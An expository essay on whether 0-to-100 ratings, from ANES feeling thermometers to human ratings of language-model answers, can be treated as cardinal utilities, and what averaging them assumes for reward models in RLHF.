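# Reading 0-to-100 ratings as cardinal utilities in human feedback on AI models

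## What a 0-to-100 rating is, and what it would mean to call it a utility

A 0-to-100 rating is a number a person gives to show how good, warm or painful something seems. Pollsters collect such ratings for politicians, doctors for states of health, and AI developers for language models' answers. Most of these groups then average the ratings. Averaging treats the gap between 40 and 50 as equal to the gap between 80 and 90, and it often combines ratings from people who use the scale quite differently.

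In economics, a utility is a number that represents how much a person values something. Some utilities only rank options, while others also indicate how much better one option is than another. How much of this information a 0-to-100 rating provides depends partly on definitions and partly on evidence.

### The thermometer and the line

The feeling thermometer is a survey question that asks for a rating from 0 (very cold or unfavourable) to 100 (very warm or favourable), with 50 as neutral. The American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters, has used it since 1964. The ANES codebook entry *VAR CF0201 DEMOCRATS THERMOMETER* reproduces the wording for each period. In 1964 interviewers showed people a card with a picture of a thermometer and asked about groups in American society. Anyone with a warm feeling toward a group was to choose a number between 50 and 100,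 "depending on how warm your feeling is". Anyone who felt neither warm nor cold, or who knew little about the group, was to choose 50. The data files for 1964 to 1968 also store "don't know" as 50, so a 50 from those years may mean a neutral feeling or no opinion. From 1978 on, interviewers told people they did not have to rate a politician whose name they did not recognise.

These wordings fix a midpoint and a direction, but none specifies equal steps. The remaining guidance came from a card that interviewers had used since candidates were added to the list in 1968. Weisberg and Miller reproduce it in *Evaluation of the Feeling Thermometer*, a report on a 1979 pilot study. The card had verbal labels at 0, 15, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 85 and 100, with "fairly warm" at 70 and "quite warm" at 85. Adjacent labels were 10 points apart near the middle and 15 points apart further out. The designers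 had wanted a scale with meaningful intervals, but Weisberg and Miller judged that the labels had turned it into a nine-point ranking scale because of heaping, the clustering of answers at a few values.

Researchers use the distances between ratings anyway. Fiorina (2024) notes in *What About Affective Polarization?* that the thermometer is the primary measure of affective polarization, the dislike between supporters of rival parties. The usual index subtracts a person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own, which assumes that distances on the scale mean something.

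The visual analogue scale is a line or slider with a description at each end. The respondent marks a position, and the researcher records it as a number. On paper the line is usually 10 centimetres long, and the score, from 0 to 100, is the distance in millimetres from the lower end to the mark. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* describes this standard form and discourages extra numbers or adjectives along the line, since they can bias the answers. Krabbe, Stolk and colleagues (2016), in *Head-to-head comparison of health-state values derived by a probabilistic choice model*, point out that many researchers add numbered markers anyway and keep the name. The instrument began in personnel work. Shiina (2021), in *The Historical Roots of Visual Analog Scale in Psychology*, traces it to the psychologist Walter Dill Scott, who published a "graphic rating scale" in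 a magazine in November 1920. Medicine adopted it much later, for mood, pain and quality of life.

With either instrument, researchers see only the number a person reports. The person chooses it by applying their own rule, called the reporting function, to their evaluation of the senator or the painful knee. Two people with the same evaluation can therefore report 60 and 80. Someone can also use most of the scale for degrees of dislike and put everything pleasant between 80 and 100.

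### Ranking and distance

The standard way to classify scales comes from psychology. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by the transformations that leave them as useful as before.

On the ordinal reading, ratings show only which of two things a person ranks higher. One can therefore square the ratings, take their logarithms (leaving out zero), stretch the top half, or apply any other strictly increasing function without losing information, because the order stays the same. Even this reading needs some support. Weisberg and Miller remarked that many researchers had assumed that people prefer the candidate they rate higher, and that nobody had checked this directly.

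On the cardinal reading, differences between ratings have meaning too, so that 40 to 50 is the same step as 80 to 90. Far fewer transformations survive. If u is the original number, the new number must have the form

u' = a·u + b, with a greater than 0.

The constant a changes the unit and b moves the zero. For example, multiplying a Celsius temperature by 1.8 and adding 32 converts it to Fahrenheit. The choice of scale doesn't affect which of two weeks was warmer on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the same rule for utilities.

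Stevens also offered a quick test. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares all its values, it is not an interval scale, meaning one whose distances count. To apply this test to language models, suppose that a person rates two models' answers to two prompts (the texts a user gives a model). Model A gets 50 on both prompts, and Model B gets 20 on one and 75 on the other. Replacing every rating x with x²/100 leaves 0 at 0 and 100 at 100 and keeps all the ratings in the same order.

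| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, as rated | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model B, as rated | 20 | 75 | 47.5 |
| Model A, after x²/100 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Model B, after x²/100 | 4 | 56.25 | 30.1 |

Model A wins on the original ratings, but model B wins on the transformed ones. If the ratings are only ordinal, both sets of numbers contain the same information, so they can't settle which model is better. A is ahead if the ratings are cardinal, because the squared numbers are then wrong. The result depends on whether the step from 20 to 50 is bigger than the step from 50 to 75, which it is in the original ratings (30 points against 25) but not after squaring (21 against 31.25).

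A permitted cardinal change cannot reverse the result. Halving every rating and adding 10, for example, gives A a mean of 35 and B a mean of 33.75. When one model gets the higher rating on every prompt, no increasing function can reverse the result either. The risk arises when each model gets the higher rating on at least one prompt, and it is greatest when the averages are close. Squaring is a severe distortion, but in this example an exponent of about 1.3 is enough to make the means equal. If A had scored 60 on both prompts, it would have stayed ahead even after squaring.

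Stevens thought that, strictly, nobody should take means on an ordinal scale, but that the practice often gave fruitful results and outlawing it would probably do no good. The averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, so researchers should measure the distortion case by case.

### Three questions inside one word

People who disagree about whether ratings are "cardinal" often have different questions in mind, and the answers can come apart.

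One claim is that the ratings are linear, meaning that equal steps in a person's ratings stand for equal steps in that person's evaluation. Krabbe and colleagues give the example that, if a health scale is linear, an improvement from 40 to 60 is as large as one from 70 to 90. This claim is about only one person's evaluations and doesn't involve gambles.

Another concerns risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to build a utility scale from a person's choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the method with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until they like the lottery exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok is at 75 on an expected-utility scale that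 puts Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 100. Now suppose that the same person, asked for ratings, gives Amsterdam 0, Bangkok 60 and Cardiff 100. The 60 may be a poor report of how much they like Bangkok, or it may be a good report from someone who dislikes taking chances and so wants a high chance of Cardiff before giving up a certain trip. In the second case, the ratings would be linear in how much the person likes each holiday but would still fail to predict their choices between gambles.

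Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, connect the rating of chatbots to risk. A text generator is a lottery because the prompt and the output vary, and the user gets one draw. Anyone who ranks generators by their average rating is estimating the expected utility of each lottery. This presupposes cardinal numbers because, as they write, "we cannot average rankings".

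Another property is comparability, which means that the same number, or the same step, has the same meaning for different people or at different times. Nothing described so far guarantees it. Two travellers may rank the holidays alike and accept the same three-quarters lottery even if Cardiff is a dream come true for one and the least bad option for the other, because a and b in the formula can differ from person to person. How much this matters depends on the study's design. If every rater scores both models, a generous rater raises both totals equally, so only the size of the steps has to match. If different people rate different models, one model can score higher just because its raters are more generous.

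### From feedback to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a procedure for training language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's preferences among its responses and use them to train a reward model, which predicts a score for a response. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on problems with checkable solutions. Developers use it for style and other qualities that are hard to specify, where human judgement is the only standard available.

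*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists several forms of feedback: rankings of groups of responses, scores from 1 to 5 followed by a ranking, and pairwise comparisons, in which a person only picks the better of two responses. Developers often reduce the richer forms to pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, because pairs are easy to train on. A pair rated 90 and 20 then looks the same in the data as a pair rated 61 and 60. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example of a pairwise preference from PRISM, a dataset of people's 0-to-100 ratings of language-model responses.

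A developer who keeps the ratings can train the reward model by regression. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) does this with five-point ratings, training the model to reduce the squared difference between its predicted rating and the human one. A model trained this way learns to predict average ratings, and averaging treats the ratings as cardinal. If two raters give one response 50 and 50 and another response 20 and 75, the arithmetic in the table above applies unchanged, but it also assumes that the two raters' numbers are comparable.

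Pairwise comparisons seem to avoid the problem, since nobody has to produce a number. Krabbe and colleagues, writing about health, see an advantage in that, because people in daily life mostly choose between things and rarely attach numbers to them. But the reward model still has to output a number, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies it. This formula infers scores from comparisons by making the chance of winning depend on the score difference. If responses 1 and 2 have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

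P(response 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one reward is higher by 1, that response has a 73% chance, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4. Training searches for the rewards that make people's recorded choices most probable. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so Liu and colleagues stress that only differences between rewards can be learned from the data.

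Those differences are cardinal quantities, and they rest on an assumption about error. As Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the assumption is that each response has a fixed true value, each annotator sees it with some personal bias, and the difference between two biases follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. With a normal distribution instead, the same choices yield a different scale. For example, the lead of a response that wins 99% of the time is 2.09 times that of one that wins 90% of the time under the logistic distribution, but 1.82 times under the normal. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair, so the reward model has to infer the winning percentages from other, similar pairs.

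A deeper objection would hold even with unlimited data. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two hypothetical pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would pick the better response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign about the same size to both improvements. Its unit measures how reliably people agree that one response is better, which is a poor guide to how much the difference matters.

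Some developers record how strong each preference is, as well as which response won. Wang and colleagues had annotators mark each preference as slightly better, better or much better, and one version of the training formula multiplies the penalty for a mistake by 1, 2 or 3 accordingly. This is another cardinal reading, here of verbal labels, because one "much better" counts as much as three cases of "slightly better".

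The last step uses whatever scale the reward model has learned. In the standard form that Liu and colleagues give, training maximizes the average reward over prompts and responses, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Both parts depend on the distances between rewards. In the average, a large gain on one prompt can offset small losses on others, and the penalty determines how much reward a departure from the old behaviour must add to be worthwhile.

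Sun and colleagues argue that this much isn't necessary, because a reward model only has to identify the better response, and any increasing transformation of the true reward will do that. They are right about the common case where a system generates several answers to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score, since only the order of the scores matters there. But the argument fails when training has to trade off response quality on one prompt against quality on another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred model among those available. Their result holds even though they set comparability aside by taking the developer's preferences as the ones to satisfy.

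Whitfill and Slocum observed such trades when they followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimization, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Average performance improved, but the training loss, a rough proxy for quality, ended up worse than at the start on 27% of the examples. The comparisons contained no information about whether the average improvement justified the decline on those examples.

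## Theory: the assumptions that turn ratings into utilities

Suppose that person i values a language model's response at u and gives it the rating r. Then

r = f_i(u),

where f_i is that person's reporting function. Researchers see r and never u, so whatever they do with ratings rests on some assumption about the shape of f_i. Ranking takes a weak assumption. Averaging takes much stronger ones.

### What each use of a rating requires

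Ranking two responses by one person's ratings only requires f_i to be strictly increasing, meaning that the person gives a higher number to a response they value more. People who round to the nearest ten already violate this a little, since they can give 70 to two responses of slightly different quality.

To average one person's ratings over many prompts, f_i has to be a straight line,

f_i(u) = a_i·u + b_i, with a_i greater than 0,

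where a_i is the rater's slope and b_i the rater's offset. The gap between two models' average ratings is then a_i times the gap between their average evaluations. The offset cancels and the slope is positive, so the right model wins. If f_i bends, the wrong one can.

When many people rate both models, the offsets still cancel, but the gap between the models' average ratings is the mean of a_i times each person's utility gap, so the slopes act as weights. Suppose two raters see the same range of quality in a set of responses, but one spreads their ratings from 0 to 100 and the other from 40 to 60. The first has five times as much influence on which model wins, only because they use more of the scale.

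If different people rate different models, each rater's offset matters too. *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* (Plant, 2020) distinguishes minimal cardinality, where a one-point change means the same for everyone, from maximal cardinality, where the levels also match, so that your 7 out of 10 is my 7 out of 10. Plant holds that averages require maximal cardinality. That is right for his example, the claim that the English are happier than the Americans, because each group rates only itself. When every rater scores both models, minimal cardinality is enough.

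A large sample removes only some of these differences, although a common reply is that generous and strict raters balance each other. Offsets average out if the developer assigns raters to models at random. Slopes average out only if they are unrelated to what people like. If fans of terse answers also tend to use the whole scale, terse answers will gain from it however many people take part. Plant points out that a bend everyone shares doesn't average out at all.

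If ratings are a curved function of utility, they can also mislead without any averaging across prompts or people. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus showed this problem for memory experiments in 1978, and Mayo-Wilson works through a case in *Measured Inference*. Between two tests, recall falls by about 25 percentage points in one group and 8 in another. If recall is a curved function of memory strength, the first group may still have lost less memory than the second, with strength falling by 0.2 and 0.3 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, if an update lifts ratings of coding answers from 40 to 65 and of poems from 88 to 96, a developer can't tell from the ratings alone which improved more.

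No significance test will detect this. Mayo-Wilson points out that a test compares two sets of numbers, while the researcher usually wants to know about the attitudes behind them. A conclusion about the attitudes follows deductively from one about the ratings if differences in the attitude are meaningful and the rating is a linear function of it. A researcher could instead say that they care only about high ratings. Mayo-Wilson accepts the equivalent reply for memory only if recall rates, and differences between them, predict something else worth knowing. The same condition seems fair for chatbot ratings.

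### Averaging over prompts and the expected-utility axioms

Even a perfectly straight reporting function isn't enough to get from ratings of single responses to a preference between systems. People can care about the spread of a system's answers in ways an average misses. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that ranking systems by average rating captures a rater's preferences only if the rater is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which means satisfying four axioms. For any systems X, Y and Z:

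- Completeness: the rater prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: X is at least as good as Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)Z, for any p above 0 and up to 1.

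The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a service that sends a share p of its requests to X and the rest to Z. Independence means that mixing the same share of a third system into both options never changes which option the rater prefers. If all four axioms hold, there is a utility function such that the rater prefers whichever system has the higher expected utility, and averaging makes sense.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think that independence often fails for text generators. Suppose a company prefers generator X to Y, neither of which ever produces offensive text, and a third generator, Z, sometimes swears. If a little of Z is mixed into both X and Y, the company may be unable to use either mixture because of public outcry or a lawsuit, which would leave it indifferent between them. Expected utility would still rank the mixture with X higher, so no average of ratings can reproduce this company's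 preferences.

One could reply that the example describes the outcomes badly. The company will shelve both mixtures, so it is choosing between identical results rather than two streams of text, and being indifferent between identical results breaks no axiom. That reply may well defend the axiom, but it doesn't justify averaging the ratings, because the outcomes that now matter are lawsuits and withdrawals, which nobody asked the raters to rate. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky limit their objection to settings where some output could make a system unusable. They accept independence for a tool with a few users who can each lose only a limited amount.

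Even a rater who satisfies every axiom faces a related problem, because the scale stops at 0. Suppose model X scores 80 on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and gives dangerous advice on the last one, which the rater scores 0. Its average is 79.92, so it beats model Y, which scores 79 on every prompt. For Y to win, the dangerous answer would have to score below −920. A rater could reserve 0 for the worst thing a model might ever write, but then nearly all ordinary answers would crowd together near 100. Pairwise comparisons don't solve the problem, since X wins 999 of them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky likewise object that a system can win most comparisons and still be the worse choice if it sometimes fails catastrophically.

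Even if a rater has a utility function, their ratings may not report it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two approaches: start with utilities and derive what a person should prefer, or start with preferences and derive the utilities. The axioms belong to the second approach. They guarantee that some utility function fits the rater's choices between systems, but not that the rating of a single answer comes from that function. As in the holiday example, honest ratings can fail to predict choices. A rater might give every answer from system X a 70, and give half of system Y's answers a 50 and the other half a 95. Y's average is higher, at 72.5, but the rater might still prefer X because it is dependable. How often real ratings fail to predict choices between real gambles is an empirical question.

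### Averaging over people and the end points

Even if each rater satisfies the axioms and reports utilities honestly, the ratings can't simply be averaged, because the axioms don't fix the slope or offset of each person's utility function. Boutilier (2003) studied this problem for programs that must act for a user whose utility function is unknown. Such a program can average expected utility over the functions the user might have, a quantity he calls expected expected utility. But its decisions then depend on how each function is scaled, even though rescaling a function doesn't change the preferences it describes.

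Ethayarajh and Jurafsky carry his solution over to raters. Besides continuity, it has two parts. Everyone must agree on which outcome is best and which is worst, and everyone must give those two outcomes the same end values. It works because a straight line has only two free constants, and two fixed points use them up. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives the rescaling that puts the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1:

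u' = (u − u_worst) / (u_best − u_worst).

Rescaling each rater's utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives a response 0.75 whether the rater puts it at 55 on a range of 40 to 60 or at 75 on a range of 0 to 100.

Machine translation may meet the condition. A developer can show every rater a correct translation and an incorrect one, and ask them to treat these as the two ends of the scale. Few people would insist that another translation is far better than the correct one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point to WMT, an annual translation competition that since 2017 has used continuous scales, hired translators as raters and supplied a reference for the top of the scale. They also want a reference for the bottom, because a top reference alone leaves one constant free.

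Nothing comparable exists for a story or a chat. One reader's ideal is a ghost story and another's is a farce, so no single text belongs at 100. Each person's ratings could be rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 100, but the result would then depend on which stories the person happened to see. If someone read five dull stories, the tiny differences between their ratings would be stretched over the whole scale. Standardizing, which means subtracting a rater's mean and dividing by the rater's spread, has a similar weakness, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reject it as a general solution. For open-ended tasks, they would rather ask people about whole systems than have them rate single outputs.

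I think they overstate the case in two places, or at least their text can give the wrong impression.

Their example of incompatible raters has one person scoring between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. If both people rate both systems, the ranking is unaffected, because the two ranges are equally wide and the offsets cancel. The ranking can be distorted when the widths differ or when the raters see different systems. The theorem they take from Boutilier shows that shared end points are sufficient, but they treat shared end points as necessary. Any two outcomes that everyone values alike would fix the two constants just as well. For fiction, two sample stories, one weak and one good, might work.

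Nobody can check from ratings or choices whether a story, or a correct translation, is worth the same to two people. Giving everyone's best and worst the same end values is therefore partly a decision about how much each person's preferences should count. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows where this decision enters. As Brandl (2020) summarizes it in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, if individuals and society all maximize expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society's utility is a linear combination of the individuals' utilities. The theorem supports a weighted sum of ratings but doesn't determine the weights. Relative utilitarianism sets them by scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 and adding them with equal weight. This is a defensible rule about fairness, and a developer who averages rescaled ratings has adopted it.

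Harsanyi's setting also assumes that people agree on the probabilities. Brandl cites Philippe Mongin's result that when people differ in both their beliefs and their utilities, society can respect unanimous preferences only by copying one person's preferences. Evaluators avoid part of this problem because they choose the mix of prompts themselves. The problem remains when raters disagree about whether a medical answer is true, because each rating then combines how much the rater values a correct answer with how likely they think this one is to be correct.

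### When a higher number isn't a preference

There is a more cautious way to read ratings, which gives up some of the order as well as the distances. Regenwetter, Hsu and Kuklinski (2019), in *Towards Meaningful Inferences From Attitudinal Thermometer Ratings*, start from the idea that a person who gives two candidates different scores may or may not prefer one of them. It depends on the person's discrimination threshold, the smallest difference between two ratings that shows a real preference. Person i prefers a to b only if

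r_i(a) > r_i(b) + t_i,

where t_i is the threshold. Mathematicians call the resulting order a semiorder.

Suppose Ana has a threshold of 5 and Ben has one of 20, and both rate responses a and b.

| | Rating of a | Rating of b | Gap | Threshold | Real preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 50 | 10 | 5 | a |
| Ben | 75 | 60 | 15 | 20 | none |

Ben's rating of a is higher than Ana's 60, and his gap between a and b is larger than hers, but he would be equally happy with either. Only Ana prefers a. Averaging their ratings can therefore favor the wrong option. If Ben had rated a at 62 and b at 75, the means would be 61 for a and 62.5 for b, and b would win despite Ana's preference for a.

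Using thresholds as a common unit to compare people, so that Ana's lead counts as 2 and Ben's as 0.75, requires assuming that one just-detectable step is worth the same to everybody. It's hard to see why it should be. A professional editor notices differences between two paragraphs that most readers miss, but that doesn't mean she has more at stake.

Thresholds also violate transitivity, one of the expected-utility axioms. Suppose Ben rates three responses 50, 65 and 80. He is indifferent between 50 and 65, and between 65 and 80, but he prefers 80 to 50. To him, the response at 50 is at least as good as the one at 65, and the one at 65 is at least as good as the one at 80, but the one at 50 is not at least as good as the one at 80. Anyone with a real threshold therefore fails to meet Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's conditions, even when no output is offensive.

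How much this matters depends on what the threshold represents. *On the model dependence of majority preference relations* (Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley, 2002) justifies it partly by the unreliability of ratings, since someone who rates two candidates 50 and 55 might rate them 60 and 50 a short time later. If unreliability is the only reason for the threshold, it is a way of handling noise, which averaging also does. A 3-point average lead over thousands of raters can then be real even if no single rater's 3-point gap means anything. But if people are indifferent between options whose ratings differ by less than the threshold, the 3 points may reflect nothing that anyone cares about. Ratings collected only once can't distinguish these cases.

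The 2002 paper also tested how much the threshold changes a result. It took feeling-thermometer ratings from four American elections with three major candidates each, applied one threshold to all respondents, and found which candidate a majority preferred in each pair. In 1968 the order was Nixon, Humphrey, Wallace at every threshold below 97, and in 1992 it was Clinton, Bush, Perot at every threshold below 100. In 1980 Carter led Reagan at thresholds up to 30 and trailed him above that. In 1996 Dole led Clinton only at thresholds from 50 to 84.

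These results are fairly reassuring. A voter with a threshold of 50 would be indifferent between a candidate rated 20 and one rated 70, so the 1996 reversal can be set aside, and even a threshold of 30 is large. But Regenwetter and colleagues note that it would be more appropriate to let thresholds differ between respondents. The order could then reverse at smaller thresholds, for example if one candidate's supporters needed larger gaps than the other's. The method also counts voters rather than averaging their ratings, so it doesn't test whether the average ratings were sound.

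### The case for taking the numbers at face value

Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, argues that ordinary people probably don't fall far short of these assumptions, even though the assumptions look demanding. He writes about questions such as "How happy are you, from 0 to 10?", but expects much of the argument to apply to other ratings.

Plant begins with the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that conversation is cooperative, in that speakers choose their words so as to be understood. A person facing a vague scale also wants to be understood, but can't ask other respondents how they are using it. The economist Thomas Schelling studied problems like this. When he asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York without being able to communicate, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station.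 Plant thinks rating scales also have a focal point, an option that stands out among many that would work. He suggests that people treat the steps as equal, because they are used to equal steps in height, weight and money, and take the two ends as the realistic limits of whatever they are rating. If everyone does this, the scale is both linear and comparable between people.

He defends the choice of end points by considering the alternatives. If someone sets the top too low, the top number has to cover a wide range of feelings, which distorts the scale. Someone who sets it far above anything realistic has to pick an arbitrary distance that nobody else would guess.

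The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed that reports of happiness follow an S-shaped function, the arc tangent, instead of a straight line. One point on the scale then covers a small change in happiness near the middle and a huge one near the ends. He reasoned that happiness has no logical limit, so a linear scale covering every possible level would show losing one's job as a move from 5.1 to 5.100002. Plant answers that nobody could guess how strongly another person's scale bends, so a respondent who used a curved scale would be misunderstood. He adds that the curve is unnecessary if the scale's endpoints are realistic limits.

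The argument depends on the premise that respondents want to convey their evaluations accurately. Plant acknowledges that describing what would be rational doesn't prove people do it. A voter may give the other party 0 to make a point. A rater who knows that a company will average the scores can gain influence by exaggerating, and a paid annotator may mostly want to finish. Focal points can also make ratings nonlinear. On the old thermometer card, the most salient numbers were the labelled ones, which were unevenly spaced.

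People seem less likely to share end points when rating chatbots than when rating happiness. Plant expects shared end points for happiness because human biology and experience give everybody a similar idea of the highest highs and lowest lows. He concedes that this doesn't hold for height. A Dutchman and an Albanian will mean different things by "very tall", because the average man is about three and a half inches taller in the Netherlands. He says the same of health, which people judge against their own age group. The realistic limit for a model's answer is more like height than happiness in this respect, because it depends on which models a person has used and rises every few months.

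As a fallback, Plant argues that any deviations are too small to matter. The best-known challenge comes from the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, who pointed out that people in the top category could be hundreds of times happier than those in the category just below, and that many findings about happiness reverse under such assumptions. Plant replies that Bond and Lang show what would follow if people used a strongly bent scale, but not that anyone does. He also cites Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik, who redid the analysis and found that, for almost all the variables of interest, a reversal was impossible or would require an implausibly bent scale.

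That is a good reply about unemployment and happiness, where the differences are large. It is weaker for language models, because developers often compare a system with a slightly better version of itself. A fairly mild curve in the relationship between ratings and utility can erase model A's lead over model B in the earlier table (50 and 50 against 20 and 75). The reply therefore works only if the curvature is small compared with the gap being measured.

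Plant also makes an argument about the burden of proof. He says being unsure how people use the scale is no reason to give up the cardinal reading, because uncertainty spreads the possible answers around the face value, and only a specific belief about the direction of the error would move the best estimate away from it. But the estimate can move even when someone seems to have no such belief. Suppose they think the true evaluation behind a rating x is equally likely to be x²/100 or 10√x, which bend in opposite directions. Model A's expected lead over B then drops from 2.5 points to about zero. If they replace 10√x with the mirror image of x²/100, which is 100 − (100 − x)²/100, the lead is 2.5 again. Both pairs seem neutral about the direction of the error, yet they give different estimates.

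### Scales between ordinal and interval

Still, Plant seems right that "ordinal or cardinal?" is too crude a question, and *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2022) criticizes the standard theory on this ground. Under that theory, a conclusion drawn from an ordinal scale must hold under every increasing transformation of the scale. The conclusion that A has a higher average rating than B meets this requirement only under a strict condition called first-order stochastic dominance: the share of A's ratings at or below each point on the scale must be no larger than B's, and at some point it must be smaller.

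The condition is a bit easier to meet than winning every prompt. Suppose A gets ratings of 30 and 80 on two prompts, and B gets 75 and 20. B wins the first prompt, but A's higher rating is above B's higher rating, and A's lower rating is above B's lower rating, so no order-preserving stretch of the scale can put B's average ahead. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) recommends that researchers test for this kind of order between whole distributions before they compare responses in any other way. With several raters, the guarantee holds for the pooled ratings only if all raters share one reporting function. Otherwise, researchers have to check the condition separately for each rater.

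Larroulet Philippi objects that researchers usually know more than the order, even when they don't know that the steps are equal. He imagines an "ordinal*" scale, for which the permitted transformations are the increasing ones that never get steeper. For ratings, this means that a one-point increase near the bottom is worth at least as much as a one-point increase near the top. This assumption requires less knowledge than equal steps, but it is enough to settle some cases. Squaring is no longer allowed because it makes the upper steps bigger, so model A stays ahead of model B under every permitted transformation.

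He then asks what a researcher would have to believe to justify the ban on averaging ordinal ratings. Suppose K measures how reliable the scale is for comparing averages, from about 0, where the steps are wildly unequal, to 1, where they are equal. At K = 1, a higher average rating proves a higher average evaluation. At intermediate values, it is weaker evidence. It is no evidence only if the researcher is certain that K is close to 0, which is a strong belief about the steps, whereas people associate ordinal scales with ignorance about them. Even someone who considers all values of K equally likely should learn something from an average. "Ordinal" and "interval" are therefore the extremes of a range, and most real scales probably lie between them.

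His example is the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by their ability to scratch one another. Textbooks use it as the standard example of an ordinal scale, but Friedrich Mohs thought the steps were similar in size, except the one between 9 and 10, and later measurements largely confirmed this.

A defender of the ban can object that real ignorance is an inability to rule anything out, which some philosophers represent with a set of probability distributions rather than a single one spread evenly over K. Larroulet Philippi grants in a footnote that this gives a better picture of an ordinal scale. But on that picture, a scale is no longer purely ordinal once researchers know enough to exclude some extreme spacing, and they nearly always do. This seems persuasive, but it establishes only that an average of ratings can count as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the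 particular comparison, because unequal steps distort some averages but not others.

For models A and B, we can calculate how unequal the points on the scale would have to be to reverse the result. B loses 30 points on one prompt and gains 25 on the other, so it is better only if a point between 50 and 75 is worth, on average, more than 1.2 times a point between 20 and 50. If A had scored 60 on both prompts, B would lose 40 points and gain 15, and the upper points would have to be worth more than about 2.7 times as much as the lower ones. A researcher who could show that no point on the scale is worth more than twice any other could therefore conclude that A is better in the second case, though the first would remain open. This would not require showing that all points are worth the same.

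Such a bound has to come from outside the ratings. Temperature is the standard example of success. Early thermoscopes showed only which of two things was hotter. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, credits the chemist Joseph Black's work around 1760 with making it possible to distinguish thermoscopes from thermometers, on which the differences between readings are meaningful. He argues that psychologists who want to know whether attitudes are quantities would learn more from that history than from the axioms of measurement theory.

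## Survey distributions: where answers cluster on the scale

Charts of 0-to-100 ratings have tall spikes at a few values and almost nothing between them. The spikes don't show whether the steps on the scale are equal, because someone who rounds to the nearest ten may still be using a linear scale. But they help show where the numbers come from. If a spike at 85 disappears when the label beside 85 is removed, the label produced the spike, and the people who chose 85 probably never decided that their feeling was worth 85 rather than 80.

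### The 1979 card experiment

In the 1978 election study, interviewers handed people the thermometer card with nine labelled points and asked them to rate Jimmy Carter, Gerald Ford, Edward Kennedy, Ronald Reagan and Jerry Brown. Of more than 10,000 ratings, 96% fell on one of the nine labelled numbers. For a pilot study the next spring, Weisberg and Miller made a new card with words only at 0, 50 and 100, and interviewers used it to ask about the same five politicians.

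| Rating | Nine labels, 1978 | Three labels, March 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.1% | 24.2% |
| 0 or 100 | 12.9% | 13.2% |
| 15, 30, 40, 60, 70 or 85 | 66.1% | 23.2% |
| 25 or 75 | 0.9% | 14.8% |
| Other multiples of 5 | 2.8% | 20.6% |
| Anything else | 0.2% | 4.1% |

With the new card, only 60.5% of ratings fell on the nine old values. The ten most popular numbers covered 77% of all ratings, a share that the top five had covered in 1978.

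Weisberg and Miller called the old scale ordinal because people seemed to be choosing phrases rather than numbers. If so, the designers chose the 15-point gap between "fairly warm" and "quite warm". If they had printed "quite warm" beside 80, and everyone at 85 had followed the phrase, the average rating in 1978 would have been about 0.8 points lower with no change in anyone's feelings. The order of the phrases would have stayed the same, and it does seem to have been meaningful, since the ratings mostly agreed with people's direct rankings of the candidates. The designers may have guessed the right spacing too, but we can't tell from the ratings.

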